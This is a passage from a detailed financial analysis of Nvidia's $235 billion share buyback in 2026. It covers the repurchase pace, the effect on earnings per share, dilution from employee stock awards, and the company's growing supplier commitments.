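| Repurchases to late September | −14.3 | 85.0 |
| Increase announced September 28 | +150.0 | 235.0 |
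| Repurchases to October 25 | −7.7 | 227.3 |

Nvidia therefore spent about $22.0 billion on its shares in the third quarter. The company reported returning $28.1 billion to shareholders, and subtracting about $6.0 billion of dividends gives nearly the same figure.

The reconciliation also suggests that Nvidia's repurchases sped up slightly, from about $1.6 billion a week in the nine weeks before the announcement to $1.9 billion a week in the four weeks after it. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because $235 billion is a rounded figure and Nvidia may have calculated it a few days before announcing it.

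### What Nvidia has paid for its shares

Dividing the cost of repurchases by the number of shares gives the average price. Costs here include the excise tax.

| Period | Cost, billions | Shares, millions | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, first quarter | $14.5 | 126 | $115 |
| Fiscal 2026, second quarter | $9.7 | 67 | $144 |
| Fiscal 2026, second half | $16.2 | 89 | $182 |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | $20.2 | 109 | $185 |
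| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | $19.7 | 94 | $208 |

Nvidia spent 39% more on repurchases in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 than a year earlier but bought 13% fewer shares. At the late-September price of about $225, the third quarter's $22 billion would have bought about 98 million shares.

These prices look high next to the stock's price of $149.30 in late November 2026. Nvidia spent $39.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 on 203 million shares, at an average of $196 each. The same amount would have bought about 267 million shares at the November price. The purchases of early fiscal 2026 still looked cheap at that price. Nobody at Nvidia could have known in July where the stock would trade in November.

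Nvidia varied its pace within the second quarter. It bought 28.7 million shares in the four weeks to May 24 at an average of $214, 7.2 million in the next four weeks at $211, and 58.5 million in the five weeks to July 26 at $202. A trading plan that buys more when the price falls could explain the heavy buying in the last period. The $25 billion of bonds Nvidia sold in June, just before that buying began, could also explain it. Nvidia said the bonds were for general corporate purposes and didn't link them to repurchases, but they gave it more cash to spend.

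### The pace test

To spend the remaining $227.3 billion by January 30, 2028, Nvidia has to average about $45 billion a quarter for five quarters. That is roughly twice the $22 billion it spent on repurchases in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. In the five quarters before October 25, 2026, it spent about $77 billion, so the next five require almost three times as much.

A weekly rate is more exact than a quarterly one because the fourth quarter has an extra week. Nvidia has to spend $3.4 billion a week over the 66 weeks in the five quarters, compared with $1.7 billion a week in the third quarter. Even in the five weeks of heavy buying to July 26, it spent only about $2.4 billion a week.

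Nvidia would have to spend about $180 billion on repurchases in fiscal 2028. That is nearly twice the amount spent by Apple, for years the largest buyer of its own stock, which repurchased about $95 billion in its fiscal 2024.

How much of the program Nvidia completes depends on how spending grows. The next table compares three spending paths, using the $871 billion of revenue that Nvidia's forecasts imply for the five quarters.

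| Path from October 26, 2026 | Spent by January 30, 2028 | Left unspent |
|---|---|---|
| Same dollars per week as in the third quarter | $112 billion | $116 billion |
| Same share of revenue as in the third quarter (19%) | $165 billion | $62 billion |
| 25% more every quarter | $227 billion | None |

If Nvidia keeps buying at its recent rate, it will leave half of the balance unspent. Letting repurchases grow in line with revenue closes less than half of that shortfall. To spend the full balance, Nvidia has to raise repurchases from 19% of revenue to 26%.

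The last path is the steepest, with repurchases growing by 25% a quarter to about $68 billion in the final quarter. They grew by about 12% between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027. Nvidia could avoid such a steep increase by doubling its rate immediately. The longer it waits, the more it will have to spend in each remaining quarter. If it continues at the third quarter's weekly rate until the end of January 2027, it will need to spend about $51 billion in each quarter of fiscal 2028.

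The filing for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 will therefore be the first good test of whether Nvidia is buying back shares fast enough. Spending about $48 billion in those 14 weeks would put it on schedule, while spending about $24 billion would mean it hadn't sped up.

### Whether the market is large enough

Nvidia is in no danger of reaching the 25% limit, though a company with a thinly traded stock can reach it long before running out of money. Nvidia has to spend about $720 million a day over the roughly 317 trading days in the five quarters. That buys 3.2 million shares at $225, or 4.8 million at the late-November price of $149.30.

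Well over 100 million Nvidia shares traded on a typical day in 2025. If future volume were 100 million shares a day, a deliberately low assumption, the program would account for 3% to 5% of trading. The safe harbor would allow Nvidia to buy 25 million shares a day, at least five times what it needs. Even if trading fell by half, the company would stay well below the limit.

At the full 25%, Nvidia could spend the whole $227.3 billion in about 61 trading days at the November price, but it would need several times the $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities it held in July. The program's pace depends on how quickly customers supply cash. The stock market could absorb the purchases much faster, so Nvidia doesn't need accelerated contracts to finish on time.

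### Whether there is enough cash

The repurchase program and five quarterly dividends total about $257 billion. They would take half of Nvidia's free cash flow if the company turned 59% of its revenue into free cash flow, and three quarters if it turned 39%. At 49%, free cash flow would be $429 billion, and the program and dividends would take 60% of it, leaving $172 billion for other uses.

Full financial years are the best guide to the likely rate because free cash flow swings so much between quarters. Nvidia turned about 47% of its revenue into free cash flow in fiscal 2025 and 45% in fiscal 2026. At those rates, the $871 billion of revenue would produce roughly $390 billion to $405 billion in free cash flow, and the program and dividends would take 63% to 66% of it. That is above the promised minimum and close to the 65% that Nvidia paid out in the first half of fiscal 2027.

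The result is sensitive to growth. If revenue grows half as fast as Nvidia forecasts in fiscal 2028, by about 37% instead of 75%, revenue over the five quarters would total about $713 billion. At a 45% conversion rate, free cash flow would be $321 billion, and completing the program would take 80% of it. Slower growth would probably improve the conversion rate somewhat, because Nvidia would have less money tied up in unpaid invoices and inventory.

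Nvidia could borrow to cover a weak quarter. Besides issuing more bonds, it can sell up to $25 billion of commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt. It had none outstanding in July. The full $25 billion is only about half of what the program needs in a single quarter, so commercial paper can help with the timing of payments but cannot fund the program.

Nvidia can afford the program if its sales forecast is about right and it converts revenue to cash at its usual annual rate. It can't easily also keep buying stakes in other companies at the pace of the first half of fiscal 2027. Those purchases, minus the stakes it sold, came to $35.2 billion in that half, or about $88 billion over five quarters at the same pace. If Nvidia converts 45% of revenue to cash, paying for both the program and the stakes would leave less than $50 billion for everything else, including taxes on employees'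 share awards, acquisitions and any addition to the reserve.

### How often companies finish

Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach studied 450 American repurchase programs from the 1980s in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998). They found that within three years of announcing a program, companies had bought on average 74% to 82% of the shares they announced. The range reflects different ways of estimating purchases, which companies didn't then have to report each month.

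Companies varied widely around this average. More than half bought at least as many shares as they had announced, while about a tenth bought less than 5% of the announced number. Companies tended to buy more when their cash flow was high and after their share price had fallen. On this pattern, the fall in Nvidia's share price by late November 2026 would make faster buying more likely, but another quarter in which customers paid slowly would make it less likely.

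In *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns* (2012), Alice Bonaimé found that companies that had completed earlier programs were more likely to complete new ones. In *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (2015), Bonaimé found that completion rates rose after the SEC began in 2004 to require companies to report monthly purchases. Once investors could check, companies were apparently less willing to announce programs they might not carry out.

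By these measures Nvidia is a good candidate to finish eventually. It has used up three authorizations since 2023, its cash flow is strong and it publishes its purchases. But Stephens and Weisbach measured purchases over three years, and Nvidia has given itself 16 months. Even to complete the average 74% to 82% by January 2028, it would have to spend $33 billion to $37 billion a quarter, at least one and a half times its third-quarter rate. Finishing a year or so late would be in line with how companies usually behave, and Nvidia's authorization has no expiry date.

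### What fewer shares do to earnings per share

Earnings per share is the figure that investors most often use to compare a company's profit with its share price:

earnings per share = net income ÷ average number of shares

Nvidia's diluted share count, which includes shares that employees are due to receive, averaged 24.285 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2027. At $225 a share, $235 billion would buy about 1.04 billion shares, or 4.3% of that count. Any new shares Nvidia issues to employees would make the net reduction smaller.

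If net income stays the same, removing 4.3% of the shares raises earnings per share by 4.5%. Four times Nvidia's third-quarter net income is about $261 billion, which works out to $10.76 per share with 24.285 billion shares and $11.24 with the 23.24 billion that would remain. The full effect appears only after the program ends, because annual earnings per share is calculated using the average number of shares outstanding during the year. A share that Nvidia buys halfway through a year counts as half a share for that year.

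However, net income would fall slightly because Nvidia would no longer earn interest on the cash it spent. In the first half of fiscal 2027, its cash and debt securities earned interest at an annual rate of about 3.9%. At that rate, $235 billion would earn about $7.7 billion a year after tax at 16.5%. Subtracting this lost income reduces the gain in earnings per share from 4.5% to 1.4% at a repurchase price of $225 a share.

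The price makes a large difference. The last column in the next table assumes the company, including its cash, is really worth $225 a share before the repurchase.

| Price paid | Shares bought | Portion of share count | Gain in earnings per share | Gain after lost interest | Worth of each remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 1.57 billion | 6.5% | 6.9% | 3.8% | $230.17 |
| $225 | 1.04 billion | 4.3% | 4.5% | 1.4% | $225.00 |
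| $300 | 0.78 billion | 3.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% | $222.50 |

Earnings per share rises in all three cases, but the remaining shareholders are better off only when Nvidia pays less than the shares are worth. At $225, they own a larger portion of a company that has $235 billion less cash, and the two effects cancel out. At $300, they lose $2.50 a share.

A repurchase raises earnings per share whenever the stock's earnings yield (earnings per share divided by price) is higher than the after-tax interest rate on the cash. With earnings of $10.76 per share and an after-tax rate of about 3.3%, that is true at any price below about $330. But a repurchase adds value for the remaining holders only if the price is below what the shares are worth, which depends on profits many years ahead. Growth in earnings per share is therefore poor evidence that a repurchase was a good use of money.

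The repurchase also has to be compared with what else Nvidia could have done with the cash. Buying shares for $150 when they are worth $225 is an excellent investment, but it can still be the wrong choice if it means turning down a better one. If the alternative is holding government bonds, a much lower return would justify the repurchase.

When the board approved the increase, Nvidia's shares were trading near their lowest multiple of earnings in more than a decade, according to KSL's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion as AI boom*. By late November, the price had fallen by another third. Based on annualized third-quarter earnings, the earnings yield was 7.2% at $149.30 a share, compared with 4.8% at $225.

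A low multiple makes it more likely that the shares are cheap but doesn't prove it, because investors also pay low multiples when they expect profits to fall. If spending on AI holds up, Nvidia's repurchases at those prices will have been a bargain. If the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was close to a peak, $10.76 overstates what a share can earn, and even $149.30 may turn out to be too much. Spreading the purchases over 16 months reduces the risk of buying everything at the worst moment, but it doesn't protect shareholders if the price is too high throughout.

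## Shares issued to employees and the net fall in the share count

Nvidia bought back 203 million shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, but its share count fell by only 157 million because it also gave or sold 46 million new shares to employees. New shares cause dilution, which means each existing share becomes a smaller portion of the company. Part of the repurchase spending therefore only offsets this dilution.

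### How Nvidia pays employees in shares

Most of the new shares come from restricted stock units. A unit is a promise to give an employee one free share at a later date if they still work at the company. On that date the unit "vests" and becomes a share. Employees who leave lose their unvested units, which gives them a reason to stay.

Nvidia's *Stock-Based Compensation*, a note to its accounts, lists the terms of the share awards. Ordinary stock units generally vest over four years. Some awards also depend on results. One kind vests over four years if the company meets performance goals, and another vests about three years after the grant, depending on market conditions such as the return on Nvidia's shares. The board's compensation committee decides how many shares an employee can receive from these results-based awards.

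At the start of fiscal 2027, employees held 189 million unvested units of all kinds. Over the next six months, Nvidia granted 49 million more, while 63 million vested and 7 million lapsed. That left 168 million, equal to 0.7% of the shares outstanding.

Employees can also buy shares at a discount through a purchase plan, using up to 25% of their earnings. Each offering lasts about two years and has four purchase dates, six months apart. They pay 85% of the market price at the start of the offering or on the purchase date, whichever is lower, so the discount can be very large when the stock has risen. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter shows $515 million of proceeds from employees. They bought about 6 million shares, which works out to roughly $86 each. Nvidia paid an average of $185 for the shares it repurchased that quarter.

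### The tax bill when shares vest

Employees owe income tax on the value of their shares when the shares vest. Nvidia usually keeps some of the shares and pays the tax authorities the same value in cash.

Suppose Nvidia grants an employee 100 units when its shares cost $55, and the units vest when the price is $197. These prices are close to the averages for the units that vested in the first half of fiscal 2027.

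1. Nvidia records an expense of $5,500, the value on the grant date, spread over the vesting period.
2. At vesting, the employee has taxable income of $19,700.
3. Nvidia withholds 37 shares and pays $7,289 in tax on the employee's behalf.
4. The employee receives the other 63 shares, worth $12,411.

Nvidia could instead deliver all 100 shares and let the employee sell 37 of them to pay the tax. That would save Nvidia $7,289 in cash but leave 37 more shares outstanding. Buying them back at the same price would cost $7,289, so withholding is in effect a repurchase from employees.

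In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia withheld 23 million shares and paid $4.5 billion in withholding tax. It doesn't include this money in the amount it reports returning to shareholders. Repurchases and dividends account for nearly all of the $26.0 billion it reported for the second quarter, and the remainder is too small to include that quarter's $2.4 billion of withholding tax. The tax payments don't appear to reduce the repurchase authorization either. The authorization fell by about $19 billion that quarter, roughly the cost of the ordinary repurchases alone.

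Nvidia spends more on limiting its share count than the repurchase total, which excludes the tax. In the first half, the tax added 11% to the $39.8 billion cost of repurchases. Excluding it is reasonable because none of it goes to shareholders.

### Where each item appears in the accounts

The figures below are for the first half of fiscal 2027.

| Item | Amount | Place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
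| Stock-based compensation expense | $3.95 billion | Income statement; added back in cash from operations |
| Shares issued | 69 million | Statement of shareholders' equity |
| Employees' payments for shares | $0.5 billion | Financing cash flows |
| Shares withheld | 23 million | Statement of shareholders' equity |
| Tax paid on withheld shares | $4.5 billion | Financing cash flows, on its own line |
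| Shares repurchased | 203 million, for $39.8 billion | Statement of shareholders' equity; payments in financing cash flows |

Nvidia's income statement has no separate line for stock-based compensation. The company divides the expense among the departments where employees work. Of the $3.95 billion total, $3.0 billion was in research and development, where it made up 23% of the half-year's expense.

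Free cash flow excludes both the stock compensation expense, which used no cash, and the withholding tax on employees' shares, which Nvidia records under financing. A company that paid employees the same amount in cash would report lower free cash flow.

### The net reduction

The 23 million withheld shares never reached employees, so the number of new shares was 69 million minus 23 million, or 46 million. The net reduction is the number of shares repurchased minus those new shares:

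203 million − 46 million = 157 million

This matches the 0.65% fall in shares outstanding, from 24,304 million on January 25 to 24,147 million on July 26.

At the half-year's average price of $196, replacing the 46 million shares issued to employees cost about $9.0 billion, or 23% of repurchase spending. The other $30.8 billion reduced the share count. Holding the count level cost $13.0 billion in cash, including the withholding tax and net of what employees paid for their shares.

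The next table shows the same calculation for fiscal 2026. Its second-half figures are the full-year totals minus the first-half totals, with shares issued calculated from the change in the share count.

| | Fiscal 2026, first half | Fiscal 2026, second half | Fiscal 2027, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares repurchased, millions | 193 | 89 | 203 |
| Shares issued, millions | 89 | 71 | 69 |
| Shares withheld, millions | 26 | 25 | 23 |
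| Net reduction, millions | 130 | 43 | 157 |
| Repurchase spending | $24.2 billion | $16.2 billion | $39.8 billion |
| Part that held the count level | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Part that reduced the count | $16.3 billion | $7.8 billion | $30.8 billion |
| Tax paid on withheld shares | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion | $4.5 billion |

Nvidia had to spend $8 billion to $9 billion on repurchases in each half-year to offset the shares it issued to employees, however much it spent in total. Only spending above that amount reduces the share count. When Nvidia cut its repurchases in the second half of fiscal 2026, more than half of the remaining spending went to offsetting employee shares. The $3.8 billion it spent in the fourth quarter would have bought about 21 million shares at the half-year's average price. Employees were receiving about 23 million shares a quarter, so the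 count probably barely changed.

In a larger program, a smaller portion of the spending goes to offsetting shares issued to employees. At the recent rate, employees would receive about 124 million new shares between late September 2026 and January 2028. Nvidia could buy 1.04 billion shares with $235 billion at $225 each, so the net reduction would be about 920 million shares, or 3.8% of the diluted count, compared with 4.3% if it issued no new shares. Offsetting the new shares would take 12% of the spending, about half the portion in the first half of fiscal 2027.

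A lower share price would let Nvidia buy back more shares for the same money, but it could also increase the number that employees receive. Nvidia granted 49 million units worth $9.0 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. At the late-November price of $149.30, grants of the same value would take 60 million units. The extra shares would reach the market gradually as the units vested over the next four years.

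### Checking the fall against reported earnings

For the third quarter of fiscal 2027, NVIDIA reported net income of $65.3 billion and diluted earnings of $2.70 a share, which implies an average diluted share count of about 24.2 billion. That is about 300 million, or 1.2%, lower than the 24.48 billion a year earlier. Because the earnings figures are rounded, the actual fall could be between about 230 million and 360 million.

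The number of shares outstanding fell more slowly, by 200 million, or 0.8%, between July 2025 and July 2026. Over those 12 months, Nvidia spent $56 billion to buy back 292 million shares, while employees received 92 million shares.

The two measures differ partly because the diluted count includes only some of the unvested units. Nvidia assumes that the pay expense it has not yet recorded on these units is used to buy back shares at the average market price, and it adds only the remaining shares to the count. Those remaining shares fell from 166 million in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 to 95 million a year later. When a unit already in the diluted count vests, it adds less to that count than to the number of shares outstanding.

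If Nvidia's $22 billion of repurchases in the third quarter bought about 98 million shares, and employees again received about 23 million, the number of shares outstanding fell by about 75 million, to around 24.07 billion in late October. This rough estimate excludes unvested units.

The fall in the share count has raised earnings per share only slightly so far. Earnings per share rose by $1.40 over the year, to $2.70 in the third quarter. With the previous year's share count, they would have been $2.67, so having fewer shares accounted for only 3 cents of the rise.

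### Return of capital or deferred wages

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued on X that Nvidia's repurchases had done nothing for shareholders. Burry calculated that the company had spent $112.5 billion on its stock since 2018 and still had slightly more shares outstanding than at the start. Burry called the whole amount the true cost of paying employees in shares, though Nvidia had recorded an expense of only about $20.5 billion.

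Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that it had spent $91 billion on repurchases and that Burry had wrongly added the taxes on employees' shares. It also argued that employees' gains from a rising stock didn't show that the original grants had been too generous.

Burry had a reasonable case for including the tax, because withholding shares limits dilution just as repurchasing them does. Treating all $112.5 billion as pay is harder to defend. Nvidia bought back no stock from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2022 and later repurchased shares at much higher prices. Much of the gap between $20.5 billion and $112.5 billion therefore comes from the timing of its purchases. Nvidia would have spent much less if it had replaced employees' shares as they vested.

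Nvidia already deducted $3.95 billion of stock-based compensation in calculating its net income for the first half of fiscal 2027. The accounting argument is that also subtracting the cost of buying back shares to replace those issued to employees would count the same pay twice.

The expense Nvidia records for stock units depends on its share price when it granted them. The 63 million units that vested in the half-year were worth $3.4 billion when granted, an average of $54.60 each, and about $12.4 billion when they vested. Defenders of the accounting say the extra $9 billion is an investment gain that employees earned by holding a risky asset. If Nvidia had sold those shares to outside investors on the grant date and paid its staff with the proceeds, the wage cost would have been $3.4 billion and the investors would have made the gain.

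That is a sound way to measure pay, but it doesn't lower the cost of replacing the shares. The expense is the right figure for judging how profitable Nvidia is, while the cash cost of replacing employees' shares is the right one for estimating how much of the $235 billion will shrink the share count. Judged by cash cost, Burry's description fits the second half of fiscal 2026 fairly well but fits the next six months poorly, because 77% of repurchase spending in those months reduced the count.

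The gap between expense and value at vesting should also narrow as older grants, made at lower share prices, finish vesting. The average grant value per unvested unit rose from $81.51 in January 2026 to $120.41 in July, and Nvidia had $19.4 billion of expense still to record. The value can even fall below the expense. At $149.30 a share, the units granted in the first half of fiscal 2027 were worth 19% less than the expense Nvidia will record for them.

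Nvidia recovers some of the cost through lower taxes. American companies can generally deduct the value of shares when they vest, and for Nvidia that value has been much higher than the recorded expense. If all of the extra $9 billion were deductible at the 21% federal rate, it would have saved Nvidia about $1.9 billion in the half-year. This benefit has been shrinking relative to profit, which Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives as the main reason the company's tax rate rose to 15.1% in fiscal 2026.

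### Free cash flow after paying employees

Some investors subtract stock-based compensation from free cash flow, as if Nvidia had paid it in cash. A stricter method subtracts the money Nvidia used to keep its share count flat, which is the withholding tax plus the repurchases that replaced new shares, minus what employees paid for their shares. The table shows both methods, in billions of dollars.

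| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, first half |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 96.6 | 69.9 |
| After stock-based compensation expense | 90.2 | 65.9 |
| After the cash cost of holding the count level | 73.0 | 56.9 |

The first adjustment is small, at 7% of free cash flow in fiscal 2026 and 6% in the first half of fiscal 2027. Stock-based compensation has grown more slowly than revenue, falling from 3.6% of revenue in fiscal 2025 to 3.0% in fiscal 2026 and 2.2% in the first half of fiscal 2027. The second adjustment subtracts 24% of free cash flow in fiscal 2026 and 19% in the first half of fiscal 2027.

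Nvidia counts all of its repurchases toward its promise to return half of free cash flow. On that basis, it returned 65% of free cash flow in the first half of fiscal 2027. Counting only dividends and the repurchases that reduced the share count, it returned about $37 billion, or 53%, which is still slightly more than half. For fiscal 2026, before the promise, the same change in method lowers the figure from 43% to 26%.

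### Stock pay in the adjusted results

Like many technology companies, Nvidia used to leave stock-based compensation out of its adjusted, or non-GAAP, results. In fiscal 2026, it reported operating expenses of $23.1 billion under standard accounting rules and $16.7 billion after adjustment. Stock-based compensation accounted for $6.1 billion of the $6.4 billion difference.

Nvidia has included the expense of paying employees in shares in its adjusted results since the first quarter of fiscal 2027. It explained that such pay is "a foundational component" of how it attracts and keeps employees. On the same basis, adjusted operating income for fiscal 2026 would have been about $130.9 billion instead of $137.3 billion.

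Comparing older releases with newer ones is misleading because of the change. Adjusted operating expenses were $5.1 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, and Nvidia forecast $7.5 billion for the next quarter. The change accounted for $1.9 billion of that $2.4 billion increase. Nvidia's later releases restate the previous year's figures to match the new method. For example, the adjusted gross margin for the quarter ending in October 2025 was 73.6% in the original results and 73.5% in the release a year later.

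For the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia expects operating expenses of $11.0 billion under standard accounting rules and $10.7 billion on the adjusted measure, according to the release reprinted by TechPowerUp. The gap is about $0.3 billion, down from $1.7 billion a year earlier.

Nvidia now deducts employees' pay in shares from its adjusted profit. It still doesn't deduct that pay from free cash flow, which is also a non-GAAP measure and is the figure on which it bases its promise to shareholders.

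## Money committed to suppliers

Nvidia often has to order components and manufacturing capacity years ahead. By October 2026, it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The $111 billion increase was five times what Nvidia spent buying back its own shares that quarter.

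### What the commitments contain

A supply commitment is a promise to buy components or manufacturing capacity later. Nvidia said in its second-quarter filing that the $279 billion was mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities for its data center systems. Much of it came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), an article from the South Korean news agency Yonhap.

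Nvidia also reserves capacity for the later steps of production. In late October 2026, it announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers for extra capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). The deals cover chip testing, optical parts, substrates (the layered boards on which chips sit) and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one module. On November 17, Nvidia announced further agreements with partners including Taiwan's TSMC, which makes its most advanced processors, and the contract manufacturer Foxconn (reprinted in Supply Chain Market: *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, 2026).

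The July commitments fell due as follows:

| Financial year | Billions |
|---|---|
| Second half of fiscal 2027 | $92 |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 |

The same schedule in the filing lists another $87 billion of commitments unrelated to component supply, such as cloud services, data center leases and investments in other companies.

### What Nvidia has paid and what it can still change

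The $279 billion excludes inventory, which Nvidia already owns. Inventory was $31.6 billion in July, up from $21.4 billion in January. Raw materials tripled over those six months, from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion, as Nvidia stocked up on parts for its next products. Finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion, so unsold products were not piling up.

Nvidia has also paid some suppliers in advance. As of October 2025, it had prepaid $3.5 billion for supply and capacity, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, a set of notes on company filings. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it spent another $6.5 billion on prepayments and other assets, though some of that may not have gone to suppliers. Almost all of that increase was in long-term assets, which a company doesn't expect to use up within a year.

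The $145 billion total in Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) covers inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments. Nvidia's April commitments of $119 billion and inventory of $25.8 billion add up to $144.8 billion. Comparing the $145 billion with July's $279 billion would therefore understate how fast the commitments grew.

Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of its supplier agreements until it places a firm order, though changes may cost extra. The agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets. The note in Nvidia's accounts doesn't divide the $279 billion of commitments into firm and adjustable parts. In a slump, Nvidia would probably owe less than the full amount, but it could not cancel everything without paying.

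Nvidia expects to lose money on a small part of its orders. In July, it owed suppliers $2.1 billion for purchases beyond what it needed, and it had already recorded the loss.

### A nearly eightfold rise in a year

The commitments have grown much faster than sales. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 19.8 |
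| January 2026 | 95.2 | 21.4 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 25.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 31.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 39.7 |

Revenue roughly doubled over the same year. In October 2025, the commitments equaled about 10 months of production costs at that quarter's rate. A year later, they equaled more than three years' worth.

Management's explanation also changed as the total grew. Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary* said the company was ordering components with long delivery times, meeting demand for its Blackwell processors and preparing for later designs. Three months later, Nvidia said it had secured supply to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". By July 2026, it was planning for the next several years.

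On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress called the commitments essential for producing the Rubin systems and said they gave the company confidence in its growth forecast. Huang said Nvidia had secured a lot of supply but needed much more. Customers' forecasts implied that revenue could double in fiscal 2028, while the supply Nvidia could count on supported growth of about 70%.

Higher prices may explain part of the rise. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further the following year. If memory prices double, Nvidia has to commit twice as much money to buy memory for the same number of systems.

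The higher sales forecast accounts for little of the $111 billion third-quarter increase in commitments to suppliers. Raising expected growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75% adds about $21 billion of revenue, which would cost roughly $6 billion to produce. Most of the increase must come from orders for products to be sold after January 2028, higher component prices, or supply Nvidia had already planned to order when it made the August forecast.

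### Why the commitments and the repurchase balance are different

Nvidia's supply commitments total $390 billion, 1.7 times the $227.3 billion left in its repurchase authorization. Nvidia can leave the authorization unused, but a supplier with a firm order can sue for breach of contract if Nvidia doesn't pay.

Nvidia buys shares with free cash flow, which already excludes payments to suppliers. The earlier estimate that the repurchase program and dividends would take about two thirds of free cash flow therefore allows for a normal level of supply spending. Subtracting the $390 billion from free cash flow would count much of that spending twice.

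Components also become products that Nvidia sells, normally for several times their cost, while repurchases bring no cash back to the company.

It is more useful to compare the commitments with expected sales than with the repurchase balance. The $390 billion in commitments is about 45% of the $871 billion in revenue that Nvidia's forecasts imply for the five quarters to January 2028. Production costs are an even better comparison, because supply commitments eventually become part of them. At Nvidia's forecast gross margins, producing $871 billion of sales would cost about $241 billion.

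In July, Nvidia didn't have enough supply on hand or under contract to meet its sales forecast. Producing what it expected to sell from then until January 2028 would cost about $270 billion. Inventory and the commitments due in that period came to $211 billion, or nearly four fifths of that cost, so the near-term orders looked modest compared with expected sales. The $88 billion of commitments due in fiscal 2029 is harder to judge because Nvidia has given no revenue forecast for that year.

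### One order through the accounts

Suppose Nvidia orders $1 billion of memory and prepays $200 million. It pays the rest on delivery, builds the memory into systems and sells them for $3.6 billion. The example leaves out tax and all other costs.

| Quarter | What happens | Free cash flow | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia prepays part of the order | −$0.2 billion | None |
| 2 | The memory arrives and Nvidia pays the rest | −$0.8 billion | None |
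| 3 | Nvidia delivers the systems on credit | None | +$2.6 billion |
| 4 | The customer pays | +$3.6 billion | None |
| Total | | +$2.6 billion | +$2.6 billion |

When Nvidia signs the $1 billion memory order, the full amount is a commitment. The $200 million prepayment reduces the commitment to $800 million and appears on the balance sheet as an asset, because the supplier now owes Nvidia memory. When the supplier delivers the memory, the commitment falls to zero and the full $1 billion becomes inventory. Nvidia records that $1 billion as a cost only when it sells the systems that contain the memory.

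Over the whole cycle, free cash flow equals profit. But Nvidia spends $1 billion in the first half of the cycle and collects nothing until the end, which is another reason free cash flow lags behind profit while sales grow.

Suppliers can soften this by giving Nvidia time to pay. If the memory maker in the example waited 90 days for its $800 million, Nvidia would pay in the third quarter instead of the second.

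### How a supply build-up reduces the payout

Under the 50% promise, every extra dollar Nvidia ties up in supplies lowers the minimum payout by 50 cents until the money comes back.

Growth in inventory, prepayments and other assets used $16.7 billion of cash in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to the cash-flow statement NVIDIA published in August. A $4.1 billion increase in unpaid bills to suppliers offset part of this, leaving a net use of $12.6 billion. Without that net use, free cash flow would have been $82.5 billion instead of $69.9 billion, and half of free cash flow would have been about $6 billion higher.

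The same items accounted for about $6 billion of the $27 billion fall in free cash flow between the first and second quarters. Slower payment by customers was the larger cause that time. Supply could take up much more cash in the second half of the year, when Nvidia had $92 billion of commitments due but sales that imply only about $66 billion of production costs. Unless Nvidia reschedules orders or suppliers wait longer for payment, much of the $26 billion difference will go into inventory and prepayments.

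A larger build-up of unsold supplies would make the repurchase program harder to finish. At fiscal 2026's 45% conversion rate, the program and dividends would take 66% of free cash flow over the five quarters to January 2028. If Nvidia tied up an extra $50 billion in supplies, free cash flow would fall from about $392 billion to $342 billion, and the program and dividends would take 75% of it. The promised minimum would fall by $25 billion, so Nvidia could slow its repurchases and still meet it.

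### Stakes in suppliers and chipmakers

Nvidia has also bought shares in companies that supply it or design chips with it. In September 2025, it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share, or about 215 million shares. The companies also agreed to develop products together, with Intel designing custom central processors for Nvidia's data center systems and making personal computer chips that include Nvidia's graphics technology. The agreement didn't commit Nvidia to using Intel's factories for its own processors.

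In March 2026, Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other optical parts. Data centers use these parts to send data between processors as light. Nvidia received shares and rights to some of the companies' future capacity, and it promised to buy billions of dollars of products from each.

In the two optical deals, Nvidia's stakes support supply contracts. The supplier gets money to expand its factories before delivering anything, and Nvidia gets a claim on the output. A prepayment does much the same, but Nvidia gets it back only as components. Shares can gain value if the supplier does well, or lose value in a downturn that also leaves Nvidia with too many parts.

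Together, the three investments cost $9 billion, or about 2% of the October supply commitments. Nvidia has spent far more on stakes in AI labs. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, it also received warrants that let it buy shares in publicly traded companies at set prices for three to five years. The warrants were worth $824 million in July, but Nvidia doesn't name the companies in its filing or say whether they are suppliers.

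### What past write-downs cost

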